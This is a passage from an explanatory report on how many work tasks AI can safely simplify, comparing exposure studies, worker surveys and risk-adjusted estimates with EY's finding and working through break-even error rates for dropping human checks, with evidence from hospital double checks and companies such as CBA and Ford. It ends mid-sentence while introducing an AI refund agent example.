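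The figures also have different units. A share of tasks can't be compared directly with a share of occupations, wages or working time, even when all of them come from O\*NET.

### What could AI do?

In 2024, EY estimated that 66% of US employment had high or moderate exposure to generative AI. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks that involve several pieces of software, so the same method would probably give a higher share today.

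The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (27 August 2026) sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It combines measures of what AI could do in theory with measures of how people use it. This makes the categories less speculative than a purely theoretical score but harder to interpret, since an occupation might rank high for either reason.

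According to TechInformed, the bureau says its categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the work. It also warns against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, AI adoption or the replacement of workers. The categories are little help in deciding which approvals a company can drop, because an accountant who checks every figure the software produces could be in the same category as one who checks none.

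Exposure scores only moderately predict even where people use AI. In the most detailed survey of the subject, they account for between 7% and 44% of the differences in use between work activities, depending on the score.

### What do workers use AI for?

The economist Alexander Bick and three colleagues reported that survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper issued by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in August 2026 and also published by Equitable Growth. They questioned nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important O\*NET work activities for their occupation and ticked those they did, then those they regularly used generative AI for. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

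Bick and colleagues describe generative AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". By May 2026, 45% of workers used it, and more than 40% of activities had adoption rates above 20%. But only 2.8% of activities had rates above 50%, and the highest was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. No one in the survey reported using AI to drive trucks or prepare treatment areas for patients.

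The 2.8% measures how common AI is, and its similarity to EY's "fewer than 3%" is a coincidence. An activity can count toward the 2.8% even if every approval and review stays in place. If adoption keeps rising, the share will grow whether or not companies find more steps they can safely remove.

Some of the survey's evidence bears on EY's finding. Bick and colleagues used exposure scores to predict how many workers would use AI for each activity, then compared the predictions with actual use. For checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, they predicted that 27.6% of workers would use AI and found that 7.9% did. Many of the safeguards that EY worries about losing are checks of this kind. In a summary for Equitable Growth, the economists note that privacy rules and the consequences of errors are major concerns in such work.

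However, employers may have forbidden AI for these checks, or workers may never have tried it, so low use does not show that AI would do them badly. The survey found that people who do the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. The activity alone explained about 11% of the variation in whether someone used AI for it, while the activity and the individual together explained 44%. Two colleagues with the same job description may therefore work very differently, and an employer can't tell from a national average which of them still does a step by hand.

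The survey counts only the AI that people know they are using, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. It also leaves out activities beyond the ten most important. The limit that matters most for EY's question is that people tick the same box whether AI wrote a whole report or only corrected its punctuation.

Records of chatbot conversations give more detail about what the AI did. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from 2024. They classified each conversation by the work activity the user wanted help with and by the activity the chatbot performed. In 40% of conversations, the two did not overlap. For example, a user may be trying to repair a printer while the chatbot explains how printers work. The user still performs every step of the repair.

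Conversation records usually don't reveal the user's occupation, so a lawyer polishing a contract and a student polishing an essay can both appear to be "editing". Bick and colleagues compared their survey with conversation data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. The ten most common activities made up between 46% and 61% of use in the conversation data, but only 22% in the survey. Conversation records also end when the user closes the window, so they cannot show whether a manager read the contract before it went to the client.

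### What do workers want?

Shao and colleagues, the Stanford-led team whose expert ratings are discussed above, also asked workers what they would like AI agents to do. About 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks. The workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, often because they wanted more time for work they considered valuable.

The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person should be involved in a task. At level 1, the AI does the task alone; at level 3, the person and the AI work as equal partners; and at level 5, the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted level 3. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

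The scale is useful for EY's question because it separates wanting help from wanting to hand over the task. But a preference is weak evidence about safety. People most want to get rid of tedious work, and checking the same form repeatedly is tedious whether or not the checks catch errors. The person doing the checks may also never hear about the errors they kept from reaching customers. The sample is also small, at less than 5% of the tasks EY examined, and the answers date from 2025.

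### What could a company hand over once errors and liability count?

Three studies from 2026 come closer to EY's question because they account for obstacles in their estimates of what AI can do. Gao and Huang score the harm that a failure could cause. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider physical and legal barriers. *The Distillation of Work*, by the advisory firm Seampoint, adds the cost of checking the AI's output.

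#### Scoring harm

The table gives the full rules by which Gao and Huang turn an activity's capability and risk scores into an automation score.

| Capability | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A risk of 3 means a moderate loss, such as losing one client. At 4, the company could face legal action or a severe reputational crisis, and at 5, a failure could endanger lives or bankrupt the company. The largest drop in the top row is between 3 and 4, where the score falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Gao and Huang reason that a company facing legal liability will keep a person to review work such as binding legal contracts and final financial audits, however capable the AI is.

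Once each task has the score of its weakest activity, each occupation gets an average of its tasks, weighted by importance:

occupation score = sum of (task importance × task score) ÷ sum of task importance

Suppose an occupation has three tasks with importance ratings of 5, 4 and 3, and automation scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7. Its overall score is (5 + 1.2 + 2.1) ÷ 12, or 0.69. Gao and Huang classify scores of 0.60 or above as high exposure, so this occupation would be in their top group even though legal risk limits the score of one of its main tasks to 0.3.

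Of the 923 occupations, 41 (4.4%) reached the top group, 408 (44.2%) scored between 0.30 and 0.60, and 474 (51.4%) scored below 0.30. Data scientists scored highest, at 0.706, followed by editors at 0.701. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both scored zero.

Like the 2.8% in the workers' survey, the 4.4% is close to EY's figure but measures something else. It is a share of occupations, and it depends on where Gao and Huang set the threshold for high exposure. The share of tasks with a full score of 1.0 would be a better comparison, but they report only averages for each occupation. The next score below 1.0 is 0.7, so an occupation is certain to contain a task with a full score only if its average is above 0.7. Only data scientists and editors have averages that high. Other occupations may also contain such tasks, so the true share could be well below or well above EY's 3%. Someone could calculate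 it from the public data.

Some of the scoring rules fit EY's question badly. The capability score, for example, partly measures how much technical work a company must do before it can use the AI. An activity gets a 3 if a language model can do it without other tools, a 2 if the model needs plugins, and a 1 if the IT department has to connect the model to older systems. The clerk's retyping in the expense claim described earlier is probably the safest step to remove, but it would score no more than 0.3 if the company still had to link the AI to its accounts.

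The calculation also counts legal responsibility twice. The instructions give a capability score of 0 to activities that involve critical moral or legal decisions, and these activities are likely to receive a high risk score too. Gao and Huang did not raise the models' risk scores to match those of human experts because they wanted to avoid penalising AI twice for the same risk, but their definition of capability partly reintroduces the double penalty.

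The scores also depend on AI models from 2024 that were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. Gao and Huang expect the capability scores to need revision every 6 to 12 months, and they describe 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as rules of thumb. They define the score at one point as the probability that AI will fully take over an activity within one to three years, but later advise readers to treat it as a measure of relative vulnerability, which is much easier to defend.

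Other data support the more cautious reading. Receptionists are among Gao and Huang's 15 most exposed occupations, with a score of 0.64, but only 7.6% of those in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI at work. Only one of the occupations they report had a lower rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently projects that employment of data scientists, who top Gao and Huang's list, will grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems.

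#### Splitting tasks and leaving out harm

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split the same 18,796 tasks that EY used into their linked activities, producing 23,850 units. For each unit, they ask what it would take for AI to cut the worker's time by at least half. They use AI models to rate reasoning, physical skill and restrictions, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

The researchers count a unit as within AI's reach if it is purely digital, requires no more than everyday judgment, and is not subject to laws or professional standards that restrict AI use. They use O\*NET's ratings of frequency, importance and relevance to estimate how workers divide their time, and combine these estimates with the number of workers in each occupation. By this measure, 40.2% of US working time is within AI's reach.

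Splitting tasks tends to raise that share. For example, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga can split "Diagnose and repair heating systems" into a mostly digital diagnosis and a physical repair, and count the diagnosis as within AI's reach. Gao and Huang use the same links in reverse, giving the whole task the score of its hardest part.

Neither rule quite suits EY's question. A heating company might well remove a form from the diagnosis even if the repair remains manual. But it also has to consider what happens if a wrong diagnosis leads a technician to replace the wrong part, which is easy to miss when diagnosis and repair are rated separately.

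Better AI reasoning alone will probably not raise the 40.2% much, because digital work that requires more than everyday judgment makes up only about 4% of working time. Physical work is a much bigger obstacle. If AI systems could also sense their surroundings and move around, the share within reach would rise to 50.5%, and adding simple handling of objects in orderly surroundings would bring it to 65.3%.

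Legal and professional restrictions cover a modest 19.6% of working time in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's study, which counts a rule only if it prevents a professional from using AI as a tool. A doctor who uses AI to interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis, so the rule about who may diagnose often does not count as a barrier. The remaining 80.4% includes plenty of work that a professional must still approve. The researchers describe the restricted tasks in a licensed occupation as a "thin chokepoint", often a final sign-off or a physical procedure. AI could save a great deal of time on the work around that sign-off without making the sign-off safer to remove.

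They also tested a fourth rating, for the consequences of failure, and then left it out. The ratings ran from trivial errors to catastrophic or irreversible ones. The models all agreed on 51.5% of cases at first and on 86.7% after they had seen one another's reasoning, so inconsistency was not the main problem. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three other objections:

- If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, severe consequences are a reason to use it.
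- A single rating mixes how likely a failure is with how bad it would be.
- The cost of checking matters more than the consequences alone, and it changes as professions develop better checks.

These objections also apply to EY's finding. A task that looks too dangerous to simplify may be one in which people make many mistakes that AI would avoid. But because of the omission, the 40.2% doesn't account for what happens when something goes wrong, so it can't contradict a finding about the risk of errors.

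Software development shows why the effort needed to check work matters. Programmers can run automated tests on code without knowing who or what wrote it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite 2025 figures on 259 companies from the software company Jellyfish. Code changes made with AI were finished 13.7 hours faster on average, including 5.1 hours saved in review, and the rate of bugs stayed at 8% to 9%. The figures do not show that the companies could have skipped review.

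#### Counting the cost of checking

Seampoint's estimate accounts for four constraints on what a company can safely hand over to AI: the consequences of an error, the work of verifying the output, the need for an accountable or physically present person, and the difficulty of physical work. Seampoint applied these constraints to 18,898 tasks in 848 jobs, held by about 148 million US workers.

Seampoint then puts the work into five categories. "Automated" work needs little human oversight because errors matter little and checking takes little effort. "Verified" work has a person acting as an editor and relying on clear-cut checks. "Co-Piloted" work involves an expert throughout, and in "Assisted" work the AI prepares a decision that a person must make. The rest is "Human-Only".

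Seampoint estimates that AI could in theory take over or assist with work that accounts for 92% of US wages, but that only 15.7% is straightforward to hand over. That 15.7% combines 10.0% for the specialised duties of each job and 5.7% for coordination, such as scheduling, status updates and sorting email. Another 16.1% would require a careful division of work between people and AI.

The 10.0% figure is the better one to compare with EY's. The estimate for coordination draws on claims by Microsoft and Asana, which sell software for this work, that office workers spend 57% to 60% of their time on it. Seampoint adjusts for this with a coefficient it does not publish.

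Even the 10.0% combines Automated and Verified work, and Seampoint does not give separate figures, so much of that work may still have a human editor. Seampoint also measures wages rather than tasks, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's.

Seampoint funded the research itself. It advises clients on what to delegate to AI and how to control it, so it benefits from finding a large opportunity that requires careful management, much as EY benefits from its own finding. The ratings came from four AI models and were highly consistent across them (0.81 on one measure), but this doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. The full method is available only to partners, so outsiders can't explain a small discrepancy in the public figures. The low estimates for each category add up to $2.39 trillion a year and the high ones to $4.46 trillion, but Seampoint gives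 a range of $2.47 trillion to $4.34 trillion.

### Legal research under all four questions

Different studies can give very different answers about the same task, such as legal research. Suppose a junior lawyer searches for relevant precedents, reads them, and checks that no later court has overturned them. The lawyer then writes a memo and copies the citations into the firm's template, and a partner reviews the memo before the client sees it.

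AI could do much of the work of researching laws and precedents. In Bick and colleagues' comparison of exposure and use, this activity is tied for the highest predicted adoption rate of any they list, at 27.8%. Actual use is even higher, as 50.1% of workers who do legal research use AI for it.

The junior lawyer may want AI to do only part of the task. Many would gladly hand over the search for precedents but want to decide for themselves which ones to rely on. That would probably be level 3 on the Human Agency Scale, an equal partnership.

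Accounting for errors and liability changes the answer. Seampoint lists legal research as Assisted work because AI can prepare the material but cannot take responsibility for the advice. It assumes AI saves 27% of the time in such work, with a range from 12% to 50%. The 27% figure is plausible if checking is slow. For example, if AI finishes a four-hour search in minutes but the lawyer needs three hours to read and verify the cases, the net saving is about a quarter.

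Under Gao and Huang's rules, a one-point difference in risk can greatly change a task's score. If AI is fully capable of the research, the score is 0.7 when the firm would lose one client over a missed precedent, but 0.3 when the client could sue.

EY asked about the individual steps. Even with a faster search, someone still has to check whether a precedent stands, and the partner has more to catch if an AI system misreads or invents a case. Removing either check would probably raise the risk of errors. Copying citations is different because AI can put them straight into the template. Legal research might have passed if EY's raters pictured that step, but it would have failed if they pictured only the search, the verification and the partner's review, even though half of the people who do this work already use AI for it.

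### Which results conflict with EY's

Most of the published figures are compatible with EY's, including some that are more than ten times as high.

| Source | Main figure | Does it conflict with "fewer than 3%"? |
|---|---|---|
| EY, 2024 | 66% of employment is highly or moderately exposed | No. Exposure does not mean that a step can go. |
| Bick and colleagues | More than half of workers use AI for 2.8% of activities | No. The numbers are similar by coincidence. |
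| Tomlinson and colleagues | In 40% of conversations, the AI did something other than the user's activity | No. It describes the kind of help people get. |
| Shao and colleagues | Workers are positive about automating 46.1% of tasks | No. It measures preferences. |
| Gao and Huang | 4.4% of occupations are highly exposed after allowing for risk | Unclear. The share of tasks with a full score could be higher or lower than 3%. |
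| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% of working time is within AI's reach | No. It leaves out the consequences of errors. |
| Seampoint | 10.0% of wages pay for specialised work that is straightforward to hand over | Possibly. It depends on how many checks remain. |

Estimates fall sharply once researchers consider errors and liability. Seampoint's figure, for example, drops from 92% to 15.7%. This gives EY's finding only limited support, because some decline was inevitable when extra conditions cannot raise a share. The studies are also not fully independent, since they use the same database and rely on AI models to rate it. The low use of AI for checking documents is better evidence in one respect, because it reflects what thousands of workers reported doing, but it still supports EY only indirectly.

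Seampoint's estimate is the most likely to conflict with EY's. If shares of wages and shares of tasks are treated as interchangeable, and EY would count Seampoint's Automated work as simplified, the two estimates agree only if fewer than 3 of Seampoint's 10 percentage points are Automated and more than 7 are Verified. That is possible, but if most of the 10 points are Automated, the estimates differ by a factor of two or three.

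The firms also seem to apply different standards. According to press reports, EY's criterion rules out any increase in the risk of errors. Seampoint accepts some errors if they are easy to find or do little harm. A company that lets AI send routine status updates without review may get a few more wrong dates but save hours of work every week. This could easily meet Seampoint's standard, though it would fail EY's. Seampoint's standard is probably more sensible for status updates, but a company has good reason to prefer EY's for a payment run, where one missed error can cost more than a year of review.

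## How to decide whether a step can be removed

To decide which steps can be removed, a company needs to list them, ask what each is for, look up what problems each has caught, and then test what happens when each is left out.

### What each step is for

The list should describe what people actually do, which may differ from the written procedure. Many hospital rules, for example, require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites observational studies in which nurses did between about half and nearly all of the required checks. Some nurses deliberately skipped checks when the risk seemed low. An office manual may likewise say that a manager reviews each invoice carefully, when in practice the manager clicks through forty at a time. Following a few invoices from arrival to payment will show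 how they are handled better than the manual does.

A step can catch errors, meet a legal duty, make someone accountable or help someone learn. It may also serve no purpose. The table applies these categories to the steps an imaginary company follows to pay supplier invoices.

| Step | Purpose | What to find out before removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk types the invoice into the accounts | None, once AI writes to the accounts | Whether the clerk also queries odd invoices |
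| A clerk compares the invoice with the order and delivery note | Catching errors | How many mismatches the clerk finds |
| A manager approves the payment | Accountability and catching errors | What the manager rejects, and who else could answer for the payment |
| The company stores the invoice for the tax authority | Legal duty | What the law requires |
| A trainee works through disputed invoices with a senior colleague | Learning | How else the trainee could learn this |
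| A clerk prints the invoice for a paper file | Probably none, if an electronic copy exists | Whether anyone uses the file, or a rule requires it |

A step that the law requires cannot be removed, however accurate the AI is. But a lawyer may find that the law requires only a record, and that the company itself added a requirement for two signatures.

Accountability requires a person who can refuse the payment and will answer for it. One named approver may be better than three, because extra signatures can weaken accountability. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that many health workers see double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility. It also lists common reasons why checks fail, including the belief that someone else will catch any mistake.

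Steps that help people learn are easy to cut because the loss takes years to appear. The standards organisation BSI argues in *Human by Design* (2026) that removing entry-level work may save money at first, but that people develop judgment by doing the work themselves with guidance. A company that lets AI settle every disputed invoice may later have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.

ISMP advises hospitals to specify which error a check should catch and consider whether another method would catch it better. Scanning a barcode confirms the drug, dose and patient more reliably than a second nurse does, but a second nurse may be the best safeguard against a wrongly programmed infusion pump. Similarly, software is well suited to finding duplicate invoices, but it may take someone who was on site to know whether a supplier repaired the roof.

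### What the step has caught

Suppose the company handles 10,000 invoices a month, and the manager sends back 160 that contain real errors. The company later finds another 40 through suppliers' complaints and an audit. The clerks' error rate is then 2%, and the manager's detection rate, the share of errors that the check catches, is 80%.

Both figures depend on finding the errors the check missed. Counting only the missed errors that someone later noticed makes the check look better than it is. If another 100 were never noticed, the true error rate is 3% and the detection rate is only 53%.

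One way to measure how many errors a check catches is to plant some. ISMP describes a 2001 study in which researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and independent checks found 95% of them. A finance department could do the same with a few false invoices, as long as someone stops any that the check misses before the company pays them.

A check that has never caught anything is an obvious candidate for removal, but only once it has been applied to enough cases. If a manager has looked carefully at 300 invoices and found no errors, up to about 1% of invoices could still contain an error the manager would catch. A check may also deter people from submitting false invoices, and the rejection records will not show that.

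### The break-even error rate

If people make errors at rate *p* and a check catches a share *d* of them, the share of cases in which an error escapes is *p*(1 − *d*). A company that replaces both the person and the check with AI therefore needs:

AI error rate ≤ *p* × (1 − *d*)

The clerk gets 2% of invoices wrong, and 20% of those errors get past the approval, so the old process lets through errors in 0.4% of invoices. Without the approval, an AI would have to make a fifth as many errors as the clerk to match that. An AI that gets 1% of invoices wrong makes half as many errors as the clerk, but it would let through two and a half times as many as the old process.

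The table shows how the requirement changes with the quality of the check, if people err 2% of the time.

| Detection rate of the check | Highest acceptable AI error rate | How many times as accurate as the person the AI must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 15% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 20 |

The last column depends only on the detection rate. AI that is slightly better than a person can make up for losing a poor check, but a very good check is hard to give up, even if the person whose work it covers makes few mistakes.

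When other checks follow, *d* should include only the errors those checks would miss, and measure the share of them that this step catches. If an auditor would catch every error the manager catches, and do so before the money leaves the account, *d* is zero and the AI only has to match the clerk.

The formula compares AI alone with the old process. Comparing AI with and without the approval, as described earlier, is a stricter test. If the AI errs at rate *q*, errors get through at rate *q*(1 − *d*) with the approval and *q* without it. Removing an approval that catches any errors therefore lets more errors through, however accurate the AI is. If EY used this comparison, only steps that catch no errors could pass, which would help explain why so few tasks did.

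### Counting the cost as well as the errors

A rule against any added errors doesn't account for the cost of the check. Suppose approving an invoice costs $4 of the manager's time, an error that gets through costs $200 on average, and the AI makes errors on 1% of invoices. The manager catches 80% of errors, whether a clerk or the AI made them. The table excludes the cost of preparing the invoice.

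| Process | Escaped errors | Expected loss per invoice | Cost of approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, with approval | 0.4% | $0.80 | $4.00 | $4.80 |
| Clerk, without approval | 2.0% | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| AI, with approval | 0.2% | $0.40 | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| AI, without approval | 1.0% | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |

Compared with the old process, using AI without the approval adds $1.20 of expected loss per invoice and saves $4. This change would break a rule against any added risk, but it leaves the company $2.80 better off. If the AI is already in place, dropping the approval adds $1.60 of expected loss and still saves $4.

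The second row shows that even before AI, the approval cost $4 and prevented only $3.20 of losses. Adopting AI may prompt people to remove such a step, but the reason to remove it is that it costs more than it saves.

#### Rare, expensive errors

An average error cost of $200 can leave out rare but very large losses. Suppose one error in a hundred is a payment of $100,000 to a fraudster who has sent the company false bank details, while the rest still cost $200 each. The average error now costs $1,198. With AI, the total cost per invoice is $6.40 with the approval and $11.98 without it, so the approval is well worth $4.

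The company might not discover this from a short trial. The AI would make such an error about once in 10,000 invoices, so a trial of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Past frauds, near misses and the experience of similar companies are better guides to these errors than a few weeks without one.

Often the best solution is to keep the step for only some cases. If all the $100,000 errors occur in the 5% of invoices with new bank details, the company could require the manager's approval for only those. The total cost would fall to about $4.10 per invoice, which is less than if the company required approval for every invoice or for none.

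#### What better AI would change

If AI is compared with the old process, more steps can be removed as AI becomes more accurate. If people err 2% of the time and a check catches half of their errors, the old process has a 1% error rate. An AI system that errs 1% of the time can match that without the check. One that errs 0.1% of the time can match the old process even if the check catches 95% of errors. On this comparison, the share of tasks that EY finds can be safely simplified would probably rise over time. It would rise much less if EY compared AI with and without the step. Steps that exist for legal duty, accountability or learning would stay under either comparison.

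The cost test also depends on which errors disappear. With the $1,198 average, removing the approval saves money once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.4%, but this assumes that all errors become rarer in proportion. A better model may stop misreading digits long before it stops missing convincing frauds. If its total error rate falls to 0.1% but it still makes the $100,000 error once in 10,000 invoices, the approval prevents $8 of loss per invoice from those errors alone, and the company should keep it.

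### Trying removal on some of the work

If the calculation supports removing the step, the company can drop it for a random selection of invoices below a certain value, keep it for the rest, and compare how many errors get through in each group. Someone must then inspect both groups equally thoroughly. Otherwise, the group without the approval may appear to have fewer errors only because fewer people checked its invoices.

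The groups need to be large. If errors escape in 0.4% of one group and 0.8% of the other, 1,000 invoices in each would produce about four errors in the first and eight in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each, there would be about 40 and 80, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. A small company may never handle enough invoices for this, in which case it will get an answer sooner by planting errors.

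### How much ordinary checks catch

The 80% detection rate in the invoice example is an assumption. Some of the most detailed evidence on real checks comes from hospitals, where researchers can watch nurses work and compare each dose with the prescription. The studies ISMP summarises found very different rates.

| Check | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Independent check of medicines before a pharmacy hands them out (1998) | 95% |
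| Second person during anaesthesia (2004) | 58% |
| Second nurse looking for wrong-patient errors, with a checklist (2010) | 15% |
| The same, with a prompt on the checklist to verify the patient's identity | 80% |
| Two nurses, errors in a weight-based dose (2018) | 33%, against 9% for one nurse |
| Two nurses, wrong vial (2018) | 100%, against 54% for one nurse |

Adding a prompt to the checklist raised the detection rate from 15% to 80%. Under the break-even test, AI that replaced both the nurse and the check would have to be 1.2 times as accurate as the nurse if the checklist had no prompt, and five times as accurate if it had one. A company that guesses the detection rate from a job title or a line in a manual could easily be wrong by that much.

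Checks tend to work less well in everyday practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. The two nurses checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the expected dose. These double checks made no significant difference to the error rate. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

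Other evidence gives at best modest support to double checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The second checker prevented about 29% of the errors. If the 107 hours applied there too, preventing each error would have taken roughly 124 hours. That could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but hardly for vitamin tablets. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses carried out the checks.

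Two simulations help explain these results. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred before the nurses began their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step containing the error together without noticing it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven items in the double check.

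A check can catch errors only if someone does it, so *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines*, a British study, uses a single figure that combines the chance that a nurse does the check with the chance that it finds the error. If the manager reads only 60% of the invoices and catches 80% of the errors in those, the detection rate is 48%. The AI would then need to be about twice as accurate as the clerk instead of five times.

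A nurse's check of a syringe is very different from a manager's check of an invoice, so none of these percentages will transfer directly to an office. But they are a good reason to measure whether a check works before assuming that it does. The reasons ISMP gives for failed checks, including habit, interruptions, deference to senior colleagues and too much trust in the person being checked, are also familiar in offices.

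### The argument over friction

Some people in business argue that companies have become too eager to remove slow steps. Patricia Camden and John Dubois, the EY executives who called for "intentional friction" in Fortune, describe a "tempo gap", the point at which machines start to move faster than people can follow. *EY: we found your biggest AI blind spot* (Camden and Dubois, 2026) gives two examples in which the system works as designed: a traveller's cancelled flight is automatically rebooked before she can compare the options, and a customer gets through a loan application so fast that he accepts terms he has not fully understood.

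The friction they recommend could be a pause in an approval workflow or a message that shows how uncertain the AI is. They also say that in some of the organisations they work with, manual review gradually returns after a company speeds up a process, because employees no longer trust the output. If so, a company that drops a $4 approval may save much less than $4, because employees start checking invoices unofficially, with no record of what they catch.

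Camden and Dubois draw on their experience with clients and give no figures. Much of their argument is about confidence rather than accuracy. A pause that makes a manager more confident in a wrong invoice only wastes time, so any new friction should have to pass the same test as an existing approval.

Some experimental evidence supports adding small pauses. Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, has tested them with companies such as Accenture. In one study, some participants received AI-generated content immediately, while others faced short delays or prompts to review it. The second group caught more errors without taking much longer, Gosline says in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, though the article does not give the size of the effect. She also warns that people quickly get used to friction, so a prompt that works at first may do little months later.

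Stronger evidence comes from emergency medicine, where a single doctor often makes quick decisions with incomplete information. In the randomised CHARMED trial, Yonathan Freund and colleagues introduced systematic cross-checks between two doctors. ACEP Now reported in 2018 that these checks can reduce medical errors, and 2 Minute Medicine reported that adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses. The trial is therefore better evidence that the doctors caught mistakes than that they prevented serious harm.

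The opposing argument is that many checks survive out of habit. ISMP finds that health workers often regard the number of checks on their own unit as exactly right and resist giving any up, which it attributes to status quo bias. It advises hospitals not to choose checks simply because staff have always done them. In one of its examples, the prescriber calculates a cancer patient's body surface area, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it, and several pharmacists check it independently. A nurse may then have to calculate it again, but nobody verifies that the patient is due for chemotherapy on that day of the treatment cycle.

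Similarly, required double checks made no clear difference to errors in the children's hospital, but the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose for which it was optional. Nurses may know which doses need a second check, or the nurses who ask for one may be more careful or less busy. An observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborns, seems to count against selective checks. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked all drugs. This is weak evidence, because units that take safety seriously may report more of their errors. There was also no significant difference between units with no such check and units that checked all drugs,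 and it would be strange if checking only the most dangerous drugs were worse than checking none.

The case for friction is strongest when a second qualified person thinks about a difficult decision, as in the emergency trial. Routine approvals that someone must give every time are often more likely to reflect habit. Camden and Dubois would probably not object to removing those approvals, since they reject delays for their own sake. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals require double checks only in higher-risk situations.

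### Companies that reversed course

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle calls. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The Finance Sector Union said in its *WIN* notice that the bank had offered staff overtime and told team leaders to answer calls. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

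In August the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs and admitted to Information Age that the decision was wrong. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) adds that the bank apologised and let the employees choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. The bank had mainly misjudged the workload, and the reports do not show that the bot gave callers worse answers. It could have avoided the mistake by keeping the 45 employees while it counted calls for a few months, instead of relying on a forecast.

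Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in remarks quoted by Motor1 that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product once it had the design requirements. But experienced engineers had left before they could pass on what they knew. Stan (2026) explains in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that, without this knowledge, the automated tools amplified weak inputs when they should have caught design flaws. Cutting steps through which people learn carries the same danger of losing knowledge, and at Ford that knowledge was missing from the AI tools as well.

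Over three years, Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers. They include new hires and people it promoted, so not all of them were dismissed and then rehired, as some headlines suggest. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the engineers reprogram AI tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews to find faults before production begins. Ford also kept AI for work that suits it. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants inspect details such as hose connections and alert an operator, who can correct a fault before the part moves on.

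In 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a JD Power survey of initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. It's unclear how much the engineers contributed to this rise, or how much AI contributed to Ford's earlier trouble. Recalls cost the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but they can involve vehicles it designed long before adopting these tools.

The Swedish payments firm Klarna also reversed course, resuming hiring for customer service after relying on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). Such stories probably give too gloomy a picture, because a company that drops a pointless approval has no reason to announce it, and few journalists would report it.

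Removing a step may have worked at a hospital in the Australian state of Victoria, in a change that did not involve AI. The hospital let one registered nurse check medicines that two people previously had to check, including cancer drugs and variable doses of insulin. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that staff recorded four administration errors during the seven-month study, compared with five in the same months of the previous year.

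The result is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that the change was safe. They are compatible with a large fall in errors or with more than a threefold rise. The hospital also counted only reported errors, and having one nurse at the bedside instead of two left one fewer person to notice them.

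## Safeguards, redesigned workflows and checkpoints

A company that cannot safely remove a step can still strengthen an existing safeguard, redesign the workflow or add a checkpoint. EY considers each of these three changes a possibility for roughly a quarter of tasks.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refunds a month. For each refund, the agent takes ten actions across several systems:

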